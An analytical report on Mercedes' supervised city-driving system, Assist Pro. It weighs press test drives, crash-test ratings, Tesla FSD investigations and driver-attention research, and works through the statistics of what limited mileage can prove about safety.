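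The clearest failure happened on the Edmunds ride, a loop along the Embarcadero to Fort Mason and back through Japantown and Nob Hill. Another vehicle cut in quickly just ahead of the CLA, and the Mercedes driver had to brake. The reviewer was not surprised, because adaptive cruise control often struggles with this. The software has to distinguish a driver changing lanes from one only drifting over the line, perhaps to pass a cyclist. Braking for every drift makes the ride jerky, but waiting to be sure leaves less distance to stop.

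The reviewer still judged the system "ready to push live". That seems generous, because cars cut in every day in city traffic and the next driver might not be on the development team.

The other interventions are harder to interpret. On the J.D. Power ride, through heavy afternoon traffic and crowds of tourists, the reviewer thought the car noticed pedestrians early and left them enough room, but the engineer took over a few times to give them more. On the SlashGear ride, a pedestrian who was texting stepped onto a crossing at the last second. The car braked, and the test driver pressed the brake almost immediately afterward. Once a driver steps in, a passenger can't know what the car would have done alone, so these interventions may reflect the driver's caution more than a problem with the system.

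Leaving out heise online, the rides with a stated length add up to about 190 minutes. If "a few" means three, the drivers stepped in five times, or about once every 38 minutes. The count doesn't include small steering corrections, which leave the system on.

heise online gives two examples of imperfect driving. When oncoming vehicles were pulling out to pass a stopped car on their side of the road, the CLA drove a little too close to them. On a left turn, it stayed in its lane although the other one was free. The reviewer never felt in danger.

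Von Hugo also told heise online that the system had made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart. The driver would have had to step in the other 10% of the time. If a 45-minute city drive required 40 decisions (an invented number), that would mean four interventions. This is worse than most of the San Francisco rides, perhaps because Stuttgart was harder or because von Hugo counted only difficult situations. Bolster's remark to Baldwin that the system was "more than 90% complete" refers to progress in development, not to how often the system was right.

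SlashGear's reviewer had more trouble with basic Assist, which Americans can already buy. Several times on Bay Area freeways, the car braked hard from 80 mph in the fast lane because its camera had picked up a 35 mph sign meant for an exit lane. The reviewer worried about being hit from behind. It isn't clear whether Assist Pro reads signs with the same software.

### Demonstrations in spring 2026

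In March 2026, Jensen Huang and Xinzhou Wu of Nvidia rode through San Francisco in a CLA for 22 minutes. Nvidia says the system never disengaged, according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia demonstrates hands-free driving system in Mercedes test ride* (2026). EVMagz reports that Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, has described a drive of more than an hour in the city without intervention.

"Without disengaging" means less in this car than in most others, because drivers can steer or press the accelerator while Assist Pro stays on. A drive with several such corrections could still count. Källenius's claim is stronger if "intervention" includes these corrections, but the report doesn't define the word.

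Dickmann rode in the car for an hour, from Sindelfingen onto the A81, in sunshine and light traffic with few pedestrians. He found it calm, with smooth steering and early braking, but pointed out that the ride included no darkness, rain or dense crowds. His expertise makes his technical observations valuable, but he thanked former Mercedes colleagues for arranging the ride, so he is not a detached judge of whether the product is ready.

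### Berlin, October 2026

La Rocco tried the system in central Berlin in October, around the time of Nvidia's GTC conference there. It handled a manoeuvring lorry, cargo bikes, zebra crossings and the yellow lane markings used at German roadworks, and nobody had to take over.

But on one right turn the car went a little too fast, and a cyclist had to swerve around it. In Germany, a driver turning right must give way to a cyclist going straight on, so this was a mistake, though a mild one. It is arguably the most worrying incident in any of these accounts, because someone outside the car had to avoid the car. The Berlin drive had no interventions, so a count of interventions would miss this mistake.

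### San Francisco, November 2026

In November, journalists tested the system from behind the wheel. Bierenkoven drove a 45-minute loop through the city centre with a Mercedes engineer in the passenger seat. The system dealt with a double-parked truck despite oncoming traffic, and with a scooter rider who shot out in front of the car at a junction. In both cases, the car reacted much as Bierenkoven would have.

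The only full takeover came at the four-way stop with roadworks. Bierenkoven doesn't give the technical cause. The usual lanes no longer applied there, and drivers had to work out among themselves who went first. The car had handled each of these problems separately on other drives, but that is weak evidence that it can handle both together.

Hogan drove for 25 minutes, starting in the Financial District, and saw "no obvious indecision or perception issues". One manoeuvre was unsettling, though: the car was in the leftmost of two left-turn lanes and began moving into the other before the turn, because its route included another turn a few blocks later. It signalled, and Hogan believed the move was legal. A passenger could have asked a human driver about the plan, but someone supervising the car has only a moment to decide whether it has made a mistake.

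Hogan often went about five minutes without a reminder to touch the wheel. The reminders came less often when the camera showed an attentive driver and the traffic was manageable. On the earlier J.D. Power ride, the reviewer understood that the system would switch off if the driver let go of the wheel. Mercedes may have relaxed the rule during the year, or the reviewer may have overstated how strict it was.

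Other reviews from the same month were also favourable, with one reservation:

- King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, a review for Jalopnik, calls the system impressive and praises the way drivers can nudge the car through situations that would fluster other systems.
- Stevens (2026), in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a review for Engadget, describes it as another step towards self-driving. Stevens had also written the J.D. Power account.
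- Langness, who drove for SlashGear, thought it wise that the human remains responsible, "given parts of my own test experience".

송, who summarised the American drives for Korean readers, writes that the system handled double-parked vehicles well, but that at one point the brake was needed for a pedestrian. The wording suggests the driver braked, but it could mean the car did.

Not all of these drives were in a CLA. AUTO BILD's *Was der neue Mercedes-Assistent wirklich kann* reports on a city drive in a GLC and a highway drive in a GLS. The photograph with King's review also shows a GLC, and Bierenkoven identifies the car only as "a new Mercedes-Benz". The November drives are good evidence about Assist Pro in general, but some of the results may not apply to the smaller CLA.

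Mercedes paid for Hogan's flights, hotel and meals, and flew Langness to San Francisco. Such paid trips are common in car journalism and don't make the reviews false, but the company decides whom to invite and which roads they see.

### How the car handled each situation

The table combines the accounts from San Francisco, Sindelfingen and Berlin.

| Situation | What went well | What went wrong or needed help |
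|---|---|---|
| Junctions | Five-way and diagonal junctions, an unprotected left turn, and a four-way stop where another driver ignored the rules | Long pauses at four-way stops; too aggressive for several November drivers; an unexpected lane change before a left turn |
| Roadworks | Conflicting lane markings on the A81; yellow markings in Berlin; work zones in San Francisco | Takeover at a four-way stop with roadworks |
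| Double-parked vehicles | Passed most of them, if necessary by using the oncoming lane | One car confused the system slightly; an engineer steered wider around others |
| Cyclists and scooters | Gave way to e-bikes; reacted to a scooter making a U-turn and another that shot out | A Berlin cyclist had to swerve |
| Pedestrians | Braked for people crossing away from crossings; waited for a delivery driver in the road | Company drivers took over a few times to leave more room |
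| Vehicles entering the lane | Braked for cars leaving parking spaces | Driver had to brake for a car that cut in |
| Hills | Steep San Francisco streets | Nothing reported |
| Lane position | Moved away from parked cars | Sometimes too close to the oncoming lane |

The evidence is strongest for ordinary stops at lights and signs, which the car completed many times on every route. There is much less evidence about hills, which only the J.D. Power account covers specifically.

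How difficult a scene looks to a human is a poor guide to how difficult it is for the software, as two encounters with double-parked vehicles show. On the SlashGear ride, the CLA moved into the oncoming lane to pass a beer truck while somebody was getting out of a vehicle in the lane, a pedestrian looked ready to cross, and a minivan was about to pull out after a failed attempt to park. The car handled all of this. On George's ride, a single double-parked car got it "a little tripped up", although the system can use another car's lights to judge whether that car is parked.

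Lane position is mostly a compromise. Moving left gives the car more room if somebody opens a car door, but leaves less room for oncoming traffic. Bierenkoven corrected the car's position with one nudge of the wheel. The incident that heise online describes was more clearly a mistake, because the oncoming vehicles had already moved towards the CLA and it should have left them more space.

### Is it too timid or too aggressive?

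Reviewers disagree about the car's driving style. In the December accounts, they mostly complained that it was slow. Gizmodo found the four-way stops "awkwardly slow" but thought this was safer. SlashGear's reviewer said the car stopped completely at every stop sign and waited for what felt like an arbitrarily long time. In San Jose in the spring, La Rocco noticed that the car tended to wait and let usable gaps go by.

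By November, several journalists had the opposite complaint. Bierenkoven reports that they found the car too aggressive at junctions, because it crept up to lights or accelerated harder than they liked, though it felt natural to Bierenkoven.

The engineers told Bierenkoven that they chose some of this behaviour so that drivers wouldn't feel the car was "stuck". At a busy four-way stop, a car that waits until its turn is clear may wait a long time, because other drivers go first when they see it hesitate. Creeping forward signals that it is about to go. Human drivers do this too, and Mercedes wants the car to feel as if a person were driving it.

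Mercedes and Nvidia may have made the software more assertive between December and November. The accounts fit that explanation, but they come from different people who drove in different traffic. La Rocco, who tried the system in spring and again in October, found it cautious the first time and too brisk on one turn the second time, though a single turn is weak evidence.

The driving modes Mercedes is developing could satisfy people who want a faster or slower start at a green light. They are a less suitable answer to the Berlin incident, because the cyclist had no say in which mode the driver chose. Mercedes can let drivers choose how quickly the car accelerates while keeping the same rules for giving way in every mode.

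### Results from China

There appears to be no independent English-language test of the version that Mercedes sells in China, though Chinese reviewers may have published some. T3's *This Mercedes just drove itself through busy city streets* describes a press ride in Beijing, well before the system went on sale. The ride was a company demonstration in a development car, so it provides little evidence of how the finished product drives. The car drove without a detailed map, and its display marked the parts of the road ahead that the software was still working out, typically junctions.

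Even a thorough test of the Chinese CLA, which uses Momenta's software, would not show how well the American car drives with Nvidia's. Each company trained its own networks on its own data, so the two systems can fail in different situations. For example, one might misjudge electric scooters and the other roadworks. In the comparison drives that KrASIA reported, the two companies' software performed very differently in the same city.

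Mercedes told Dickmann that it wants the two versions to behave identically apart from adaptations to local signs, markings and traffic habits. If Mercedes succeeds, a Chinese review could help an American buyer judge the car's general driving style, such as how gently it brakes, but it still couldn't show how often Nvidia's software misses a cyclist. Chinese reviews of parts that Mercedes supplies, such as the seats or the screens, would apply much better to the American car.

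### What a few hours of driving can show

These drives are good evidence of what the system can do. A single successful unprotected left turn shows that the car can make one. Passengers can also judge comfort directly, and George didn't realise at first that the system was on. The November drives add evidence about how easy the car is to correct, since the journalists had their hands on the wheel.

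Several reviewers also compared it with Tesla's system. Hogan thought it was about as confident as the late 2025 version of Full Self-Driving, and the J.D. Power reviewer felt far more comfortable in the CLA. These impressions are useful, but the reviewers were comparing separate trips from memory, and Tesla has had time to update its software. A fairer test would send both cars along the same route at the same time, many times over.

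Failure rates need much more driving. Suppose journalists took ten drives of 45 minutes each, or 7.5 hours in total, and saw no serious error. If serious errors happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no error = e^(−7.5*r*)

The usual 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which the system would have a 5% chance of completing all ten drives without a serious error. That happens when 7.5*r* is about 3, so *r* is about 0.4 per hour, or one serious error every 2.5 hours. At that rate, somebody who drives in a city for an hour a day would experience one every two or three days.

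| To rule out a rate above | Hours needed without a serious error | Drives of 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One per 2.5 hours | 7.5 | 10 |
| One per 100 hours | 300 | 400 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The assumption of no serious errors may be too optimistic. If the Berlin turn was a serious error and had happened during those 7.5 hours, the upper bound would rise to about one serious error every 1.6 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but ten drives are too few to establish that.

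The calculation also assumes that the test drives resemble an owner's driving. Baldwin, who lived in San Francisco for most of two decades, knew every road on the route and thought they were neither easy nor among the city's most complex. Nvidia had tuned the software on much the same San Francisco route that Quartz's reporter rode, and an owner in Phoenix or Boston will drive on roads that got no such tuning. Hogan reports that Mercedes says radar should help in heavy fog and at night, but none of the accounts describes driving in fog, snow or heavy rain.

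Short drives are an even poorer guide to how people behave after months of use. An owner on the hundredth trip to work is less alert than a journalist whose whole job, for 25 minutes, is to watch the car. Yet even on a single ride, Quartz's reporter got comfortable and forgot that a computer was driving, and SlashGear's reviewer could imagine texting, checking emails or dozing off. If people become less attentive as assistance improves, as ETSC argues, the comfort that reviewers praised could make the system's rare mistakes more dangerous. The early access programme will be the first chance to see how American owners cope, provided Mercedes publishes how often they had to take over and why.

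## What evidence is there that it is safe?

There is strong evidence that the CLA protects people in a crash and brakes well in an emergency, but very little about how safe it is when Assist Pro drives it through a city. Nvidia's version is not yet on general sale, and neither company appears to have published a crash rate for it.

### What the five stars cover

The electric CLA received five stars from Euro NCAP in December 2025, with the highest overall score of the 49 models tested that year. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the results in four categories.

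| Category | Score | What the tests cover | A weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult occupants | 94% | Front, side and rear crashes; rescue after a crash | Marginal chest protection when the side of the car hits a pole |
| Child occupants | 89% | Crashes with child dummies; fitting of child seats | No credit for the warning about a child left in the car |
| Vulnerable road users | 93% | Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists; emergency braking for them and for motorcyclists | Poor head protection at the windscreen pillars |
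| Safety assistance | 85% | Emergency braking for other cars, lane support, speed assistance, driver monitoring | One of two points for driver monitoring |

Emergency braking earned 8.7 of 9 points for pedestrians, full marks for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 7.8 of 9 for other cars. The tests included a child running out from behind parked vehicles and a turn across the path of an oncoming car. Lane support also got full marks.

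The turning test measures whether the car brakes when it is already heading into danger. With Assist Pro, the car also decides whether to turn, and a car that brakes well in an emergency could still repeatedly choose unsafe gaps in traffic. Good emergency braking is a valuable backup, but the test doesn't measure how often the car will need it.

The companies' publicity makes the two easy to confuse. Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026) appeared nine days after the company announced Assist Pro in the US. Nvidia credits DRIVE AV with part of that result, and EVMagz repeated the connection.

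Tesla's result shows that Euro NCAP's stars are weak evidence about city driving. Euro NCAP's head, Michiel van Ratingen, wrote that Tesla was "only fractionally behind" the CLA in 2025. By then, NHTSA was investigating Tesla's supervised city system for running red lights.

### Is there a rating for the assistance itself?

Euro NCAP grades driving assistance separately from its star ratings, according to its *Assisted Driving gradings*. It is unconfirmed whether the current CLA has such a grade. An older Mercedes, the EQE, scored 85% for assistance and 100% for safety backup, which Mercedes-Benz called the highest result ever.

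Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out the current rules. Testers give up to 100 points for how well the car assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged, and only the lower score counts. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60. Testers then award up to 100 more points for safety backup, such as the response to a blocked sensor or an unconscious driver. The top grade, "very good", requires 160 of the 200 points, so this car would need all 100 backup points to reach it.

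This is a better guide to a Level 2 system than the star rating, because it penalises a car that drives well but lets its driver stop paying attention. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Tesla's Autopilot did well on safety backup but poorly on the balance between assistance and driver engagement.

Even a top grade would be little evidence of how well Assist Pro works in town, because the protocol covers highways and roads between towns. Traffic lights and stop signs are each worth 0.6 of the 100 assistance points.

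In the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, gives awards for crash protection, headlights and crash prevention. Consumer Reports' list of 2026 winners includes the Mercedes C-Class but not the CLA among its small and midsized cars. IIHS may not have rated the CLA, so its absence doesn't mean that it did badly. The requirements listed in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) do not include supervised city driving.

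IIHS separately rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. In March 2024 it rated 14 systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. An older Mercedes system, tested in a C-Class, was rated poor. IIHS wants the driver to start or confirm every lane change, so Assist Pro would lose marks for changing lanes by itself, even if it did so safely.

The German approval in November is more relevant than any of these ratings, because the KBA assessed Assist Pro itself. Ashby reports that the approval covers lane changes, turns at junctions, and stopping and starting at traffic lights. But an approval shows only that the system met the requirements, not how often it would crash. The KBA does not appear to have published test results.

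### Recalls and crash reports

It is unconfirmed whether NHTSA's records contain any recalls or crash reports for the current CLA. Owners can check for open recalls by entering the car's identification number on NHTSA's website. A recall could be for a seat belt or a battery rather than driving assistance. A clean record would be weak evidence that Assist Pro is safe, because American customers have not been able to buy it.

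Future crash records will be useful but hard to interpret, because companies can have key details withheld. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which filings listed a Tesla system as switched on, and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

A report that a system was on also doesn't show that it caused the crash. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators later said the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). With Assist Pro, too, it could often be unclear whether the driver's actions or the system caused a crash, because the system can stay on while the driver steers or accelerates. To find out, investigators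 will need a record of the pedals and the steering wheel as well as the system's status.

### Why attention falls as the system improves

Most people find it hard to keep watching a car that rarely makes mistakes, and it gets harder as the car drives better. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few minutes has good reason to keep watching, but one whose car makes a mistake once a month can watch for weeks without seeing anything go wrong.

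Better software can therefore make a car less safe. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver misses 5% of them. Over 10,000 miles, the car makes 100 mistakes, and five get past the driver. An update then reduces the rate to one mistake every 500 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 30%. That leaves 20 mistakes, but six get past the driver. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the software would outweigh the loss of attention.

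Three studies give some idea of how people behave with real systems:

- Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts. Half of them had a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.
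- In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor. Drivers also learned when to expect the warnings, and could deal with them without giving up what they were doing.
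- Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put drivers on a test track in a car that steered and braked reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the test car did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

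The first two studies were small and used older systems, mostly on highways. The Volvo had no camera to watch the driver's eyes, and the Tesla monitored the driver through turning force on the steering wheel. The CLA has better monitoring equipment than either car. The third study is harder for Mercedes to dismiss because its drivers were already doing what Assist Pro requires. They saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

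In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence in insurance data that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models prevented crashes. Those systems did not drive through cities, so the result doesn't show whether Assist Pro will prevent crashes. But Mercedes can't assume that a driver is safer with a Level 2 system than without one.

### Do hands on the wheel solve the problem?

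Mercedes tries to keep drivers involved through hands-on city driving and cooperative steering. A driver who makes small corrections is still partly driving and should notice sooner when something is wrong.

Hands on the wheel do shorten a driver's reaction time, as Bolster told George, but they don't help a driver who hasn't realised that action is needed, which was the problem on Victor's test track.

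Cooperative steering may help with that too. In a survey of owners that IIHS published in 2025, people whose cars let them share the steering said they were more willing to step in than owners of Teslas, which switch the assistance off when the driver steers. This supports Mercedes's design, although people don't always behave as they say they will in a survey.

Euro NCAP gives shared steering a quarter of the points for driver engagement. In one test, the driver steers a little to one side at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole. The car gets full marks if the wheel doesn't become much harder to turn and the assistance continues throughout. Like Mercedes, Porsche offers shared steering. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Euro NCAP praised a Porsche for blending the driver's steering smoothly with the car's.

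Drivers who never correct the car get less benefit from cooperative steering, and they may be the ones who trust it most. For them, Mercedes depends on the camera. The CLA's standard monitoring earned only half the available points in 2025. The datasheet lists drowsiness, long distraction and an unresponsive driver among the states it detects. It also mentions "several types of distraction", but doesn't separately list repeated short glances away from the road, such as those of someone reading messages. Mercedes may have made the monitoring stricter for Assist Pro.

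Euro NCAP's protocol lets a car wait longer before warning a distracted driver when the assistance is on, for example 4.5 seconds instead of three. At 30 mph, a car covers 60 metres in 4.5 seconds. The car may use the longer wait only if it returns to its normal timing in more demanding situations, such as complex traffic. The protocol also gives extra points to systems that lock the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour. Mercedes does not appear to have said whether Assist Pro has such a lockout.

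Overall, the research supports requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in the city, but not relying on that requirement to keep them attentive. No published trial appears to have measured attention over weeks of driving with Assist Pro.

### What Tesla's city system suggests

The closest evidence from ordinary use comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), on which NHTSA has two relevant investigations.

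The first, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.9 million cars. When the investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Other reports describe cars turning or changing lanes into oncoming traffic.

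NHTSA is asking whether such moves "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come too suddenly. Suppose a car waiting at a red light wrongly sets off at a moderate 2 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes hard after one second stops it within about a metre and a half, but one who takes three seconds to brake stops it after about 12 metres, well into the junction.

The second investigation concerns sun glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not warn the driver that camera visibility was poor or did so only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2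 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still requesting data in July.

Neither investigation gives a crash rate, because NHTSA doesn't report how many miles the cars drove with FSD on. An open investigation also isn't a finding that the system is defective. But the cases show which mistakes happen when ordinary owners use such a system, and some of those mistakes are more likely than others to apply to the CLA.

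| Problem in the Tesla cases | What is similar in the CLA | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on red | Assist Pro also sets off by itself, and only its cameras can see the colour of a light | The classical safety stack can reject the move if it has recognised the red light |
| Moving into an oncoming lane | Assist Pro also uses the oncoming lane, for example to pass parked trucks | Radar helps measure the speed of oncoming vehicles |
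| Losing the vehicle ahead in glare or dust | Cameras suffer in the same conditions | Radar can still detect the vehicle |
| Warning the driver too late | The driver still needs time to react | City drivers must keep their hands on the wheel; how early Mercedes warns them is unknown |

The extra sensors are Mercedes's clearest advantage, particularly in poor visibility. The classical stack is also a promising difference, but neither company has published how many mistakes it catches. The human problem is almost the same. The unexpected lane change on Hogan's November drive is the kind of situation that worries NHTSA.

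### How much do 15 million miles prove?

Basic Assist has reportedly covered 15 million miles, but that is not evidence of how safely Assist Pro handles turns, traffic lights or four-way stops. Mercedes does not appear to have published how many crashes, injuries or takeovers happened during those miles. A mileage total also would not reflect problems like the hard braking SlashGear's reviewer described on Bay Area freeways.

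Even a perfect record over 15 million miles would prove less than it seems to. The calculation for the press drives works for miles as well as hours. With no serious events in *N* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate per mile, *r*, is:

upper bound on *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

For 15 million miles, the upper bound is one event per 5 million miles, or 20 per 100 million. NHTSA put the US death rate for 2024 at about 1.2 per 100 million miles, and its early figures for 2025 were somewhat lower. So even if nobody died during the 15 million miles, the true death rate could be up to about 17 times the 2024 national average.

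| Miles without a death | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with the US average of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 20 | 17 times as high |
| 100 million | 3 | 2.5 times as high |
| 250 million | 1.2 | The same |

This does not mean that basic Assist is dangerous. At the average US rate, 15 million miles of driving would lead to 0.18 deaths on average, with an 84% chance of none. A system five times as deadly would still have a 41% chance of no deaths. The comparison also favors basic Assist, because the national average includes city streets, country roads and old cars, while a new Mercedes on a highway should do better than average even without Assist.

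Fifteen million miles would be far more informative about ordinary crashes. US police record roughly one crash for every 530,000 miles driven, so cars with an average crash rate would have about 28. If Mercedes published the number of crashes for basic Assist, along with the types of road, outsiders could make a reasonable comparison.

### Which data from early access would help?

The early access programme will be too small to measure deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 Californians each drive 500 miles a month with Assist Pro for four months, or a million miles in total. Even if they had no crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate would be three per million miles, above the national average of about 1.9 police-recorded crashes. The real programme would need to be much larger than this to show that the car is safer than an average driver.

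It could still provide good evidence about events that happen more often, if Mercedes published the following:

- **Miles by type of road and software version.** A million miles on freeways would reveal little about city junctions, and an update could make earlier results out of date.
- **Takeovers, with reasons.** Mercedes should count full takeovers separately from steering corrections and presses of the accelerator. Nvidia could also use its simulations to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in.
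- **Attention warnings over time.** If drivers look away more in the twelfth week than in the first, the programme will have found a problem that no press drive could reveal.
- **Mistakes that other people corrected.** In Berlin a cyclist swerved around the car and nobody in it intervened. Recordings from the car's cameras could help find such cases.
- **All crashes, including those the car fails to report.** Senator Markey's office, in a letter about Tesla, points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Mercedes would therefore need to check its own records against police reports and insurance claims. Tesla also told NHTSA that its data and labelling had limitations, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

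The fairest comparison would be between crash rates with Assist Pro on and off, for the same owners driving the same cars on similar roads. Mercedes is selecting the participants, and people who volunteer to test a new Mercedes may drive differently from the average American. Comparing their crash rate with the national one would mix the software's effect with those of the car, the driver and the Californian weather.
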